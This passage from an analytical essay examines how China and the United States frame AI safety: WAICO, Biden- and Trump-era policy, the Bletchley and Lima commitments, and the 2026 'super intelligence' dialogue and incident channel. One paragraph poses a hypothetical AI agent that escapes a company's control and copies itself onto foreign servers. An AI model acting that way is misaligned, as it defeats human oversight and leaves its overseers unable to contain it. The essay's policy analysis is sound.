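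Wang also sees a gap between China's talk of inclusion and its reluctance to endorse agreements it didn't lead. In September 2024, China stayed out of both the Council of Europe's AI convention and a statement on the military use of AI. This point is weaker because, by her account, the United States and China both declined to endorse a declaration on military AI in 2026.

Other observers see WAICO as a geopolitical instrument. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Ng and Chan that it could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, the United Kingdom and India. Chinese scholars know about this reading. A week after Xi's speech, Chen was a guest on Tsinghua University's CISS podcast *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), which included a segment on whether Americans see WAICO as "A Geopolitical Instrument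 or a Multilateral Public Good".

The usual Chinese reply is that the United States is the one excluding people. Xi objected in his speech to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan, made a similar case. Jiang (2026), in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, argued that AI should be a public resource for common development, and not a tool with which a few countries compete and monopolize. (His noun was 公共资源, "public resource", which is looser than the economist's term.)

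Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) connect this reply to safety in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report that a largely Chinese group wrote for the World Internet Conference. They argue that export controls and zero-sum thinking make countries less able and less willing to work together on AI risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is at Cambridge, also signed Blomquist and Siegel's report.

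This has some force as a reply to the charge of geopolitics. Export controls do shut countries out, and a government that imposes them is in a poor position to complain about exclusive groups. But it doesn't answer the charge of censorship. Xi came closest to answering it when he argued that AI should not erode the diversity of the world's civilizations. That principle might protect a country's culture from foreign AI, but it wouldn't help a student in Kampala who asks a chatbot what happened at Tiananmen in 1989.

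A geopolitical instrument can also be a public good. The definition of a public good doesn't depend on the supplier's motives, and in Olson's privileged group a member supplies the good because it gains from doing so. China could set up WAICO to gain influence over the United States and still produce safety standards that benefit Americans. Whether WAICO produces anything useful to countries that haven't joined matters more than China's motives, and 5,000 training places won't be enough to show that it does.

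## How American officials frame AI safety, and what the two governments have agreed

American officials have mostly discussed AI safety in terms of technical standards and national security. President Biden's administration tried to develop the science of safety with partner countries while keeping advanced chips from China. President Trump's administration still wants some of that science, but it puts American leadership first and rejects global governance of AI. Even so, Trump's administration agreed with China to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warnings about incidents.

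### From shared standards to national advantage

In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The Commerce Department then set up an AI Safety Institute to work out how to test such models. A year later the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies. The network included Kenya, Singapore and several of America's richer allies, but not China.

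The Commerce Department also ran the controls on chip exports to China, so it was sharing ways to test AI while restricting the hardware needed to build it. The two policies were less contradictory than they sound. Anyone, including a developer in Shanghai, could read the institute's published guidance, but the network's joint work was closer to a club good because the members chose who took part.

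Biden's diplomats drafted a United Nations resolution calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and for help to countries that lack the means to use it. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus in March 2024. Its position on access for poorer countries was fairly close to that of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but it did not include the initiative's complaints about technological monopolies.

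Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States declined to sign the summit's statement, which China signed. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, three days before China released its own plan. The administration proposed to sell allies complete packages of American AI, enforce chip controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. But it also wanted research on interpretability and control, and tests of whether frontier models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. It proposed testing Chinese models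 for censorship too, which is the main problem Wang describes.

Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. But in the same week Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to build an AI system that everyone could trust to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. If every country could use and trust such a system, it would be close to a global public good, though Trump didn't call it one.

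When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he still opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. He mainly objects to an international body managing them.

It is unclear whether any American official document has called AI safety a global public good. The phrase does not appear in press quotations from the White House's announcement of the 2026 dialogue, or in the reported remarks of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated with China over AI. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States signed in 2023, mentions science for "the public good", but only in the sense of the general welfare.

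### The American and Chinese framings compared

| | Biden administration | Trump administration | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is to be shared? | Safety science and testing standards | American AI products with allies; testing practices and warnings with China | AI itself, training places and governance rules |
| Who supplies it? | Governments and scientists in partner countries | American companies, with government support | China, WAICO and the UN |
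| Who may be excluded? | China, from the network and from advanced chips | Rivals, from advanced chips | Nobody, in principle |
| Which risks count? | A wide range, from bias to weapons and loss of control | Mostly cyberattacks, weapons and military use without human involvement | Unequal access, misuse and loss of human control |

The Chinese column shows stated policy, and China's government has more reason than America's to object to exclusion because the chip controls target it. On the first two rows, Trump's policy is closer to China's than to Biden's. Each government wants other countries to build on its AI, and the Action Plan encourages open-weight models partly for their geopolitical value. The United States mainly offers products for sale, while China describes what it offers as a public good, but an Indonesian minister could reasonably see both as suppliers competing for the same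 customer.

The two governments also disagree about what their bilateral talks are for. In September 2026, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that China wanted to keep the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China therefore treats the dialogue as an addition to global governance, while an American administration that rejects global governance has to treat it as a substitute.

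Blomquist and colleagues say that framing AI safety as a national security matter can bring it more attention and resources, but warn that it may also narrow the risks governments consider and make international collaboration harder.

American policy under Trump fits the first two parts of this fairly well. Testing for weapons risks continued after the change of president. The administration gave other risks less weight, and in the Action Plan it asked for references to misinformation to be removed from the government's guidance on AI risk.

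The evidence on collaboration is mixed. Trump's officials have used security to argue both for tighter chip controls and for talking to China. Bessent justified the dialogue as protection against shared risks and against misunderstandings between the two systems. A national security framing may help two rivals cooperate, because each can want an early warning for its own sake, without caring about the rest of the world. It offers much less to countries outside the talks. It also leaves out some concerns that the two countries share. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between Chinese and American documents on reliability and on transparency for users, but Bessent mentioned neither in his reported remarks about the dialogue.

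### From Bletchley to Beijing

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. They agreed that many AI risks are international and that countries should address them together, and they promised to support an inclusive network of safety research. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and China nominated an adviser to it. The report is a public good in the economist's sense because it is freely published, though the governments did not use that term when they supplied it.

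The two governments held their first official bilateral talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The governments issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office. The talks may have helped each side understand the other, but they produced nothing that other countries could use.

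Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this commitment. Only two countries made it, but it supplies a global public good if it lowers the risk of nuclear war.

Neither leader had to appeal to the global good to justify the commitment. A state that lets a machine launch its nuclear weapons endangers itself, so each has a reason to keep humans in control even if its rival doesn't. This resembles Olson's privileged group. The commitment was also easier to make because neither side had to share any technology. Its weakness is that checking how a rival would make a decision in a crisis is much harder than counting missiles.

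High-level contacts resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) assessed the visit favorably, arguing that it helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue between the two countries. Specialists writing for DigiChina were less sure. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

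By July the two governments were planning talks on AI. Chinese commentators said Washington was interested because it feared it was losing the AI race, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries at that month's conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). That fear could explain the timing, but the same fear could also lead a government to talk less and race harder, as participants in the race experiment did when they fell behind.

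### The Washington summit

Chinese and American negotiators began their new dialogue on AI at their eighth round of economic consultations, shortly before the leaders' summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce announced it, and the Treasury secretary handled the subject for the Americans. Including AI in the trade talks gives AI safety a place in meetings that both governments take seriously, but it may also allow a quarrel over tariffs to interrupt the safety talks.

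Trump and Xi then met in Washington in late September 2026. Their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are similar except in three respects:

- The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
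- The White House's channel is for "SI incidents" and China's is for "AI incidents".
- The White House expected the next exchange *by* November, and the State Council expected it *in* November.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to the White House. The Chinese announcement didn't adopt the term. Trump uses it as a name for AI in general, but researchers usually mean a system far more capable than any human. The channel would cover almost nothing that has happened so far if an official took the term in the researchers' sense, but it could cover anything from a faulty chatbot to a model that breaks into a power company if the term just means AI.

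Berkowitz pointed out that the governments also did not explain which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what they would have to tell each other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

Chinese negotiators seem to have known about these gaps. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, people involved on the Chinese side said that time had been short and that both countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary proposed that the two countries define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that doesn't report them.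 It also proposed giving more countries a voice.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's control and copies itself onto servers in China and Brazil. The US government alerts China but not Brazil, and Chinese engineers remove the copies in China. The alert is therefore at best a club good with two members. Brazil may still benefit, by luck, if the Chinese cleanup keeps the agent from spreading further.

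Limiting the warnings to two governments has an advantage, though. A government that reports an incident admits a failure and may reveal what its systems can do, so it has a reason to receive warnings without giving any. If one government stays silent, the other can withhold its own warnings, a threat that would be much weaker if every alert went to the whole world. The two governments did not use public-good language, which would probably have made this agreement harder to reach. They could still publish a report on each incident once the danger had passed, so that other countries could learn from it without weakening the threat.

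### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go beyond an alert channel and into evaluations, where Bucknall and colleagues saw moderate risks in working with a rival.

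Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, during the APEC summit. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Such an agreement would have been a shift for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its wording is weak evidence of what the leaders agreed.

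The Chinese account is much vaguer. In Xinhua's Russian-language version, Xi called on both countries to increase contacts and coordination, prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control. This was Xi's appeal, not a joint commitment. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes noted that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

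Bessent went further, telling CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described the scope as "any military decisions" and then as major military operations. The difference is large, because a drone's choice of target is a military decision but not a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the standard that Biden and Xi had set for nuclear weapons. The "minimum guardrails" may just be a loose name for this agreement.

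If Bessent's version is right, the agreement covers far more than the Lima statement did, and other countries would benefit from a lower risk of accidental war. But it is also much easier to abandon, because in Lima both governments published the same commitment, whereas this time one side described an agreement on television and the other described an appeal by its leader.

In the week of the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent argued that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He saw no conflict between this competition and the agreement on military AI. He was probably right, since keeping a human involved in military decisions doesn't require the United States to sell chips to China.

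It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate session or produced any decisions. When a reporter asked in October, the Chinese foreign ministry gave no date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that the Americans planned to discuss superintelligence with China during the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, so the governments may count those talks as the promised exchange. But a caption published with an opinion piece in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

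In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on this could help the rest of the world more than the incident channel. If both governments enforced a good standard at home, people in Brazil, for example, would be safer even if their country had not joined any agreement.
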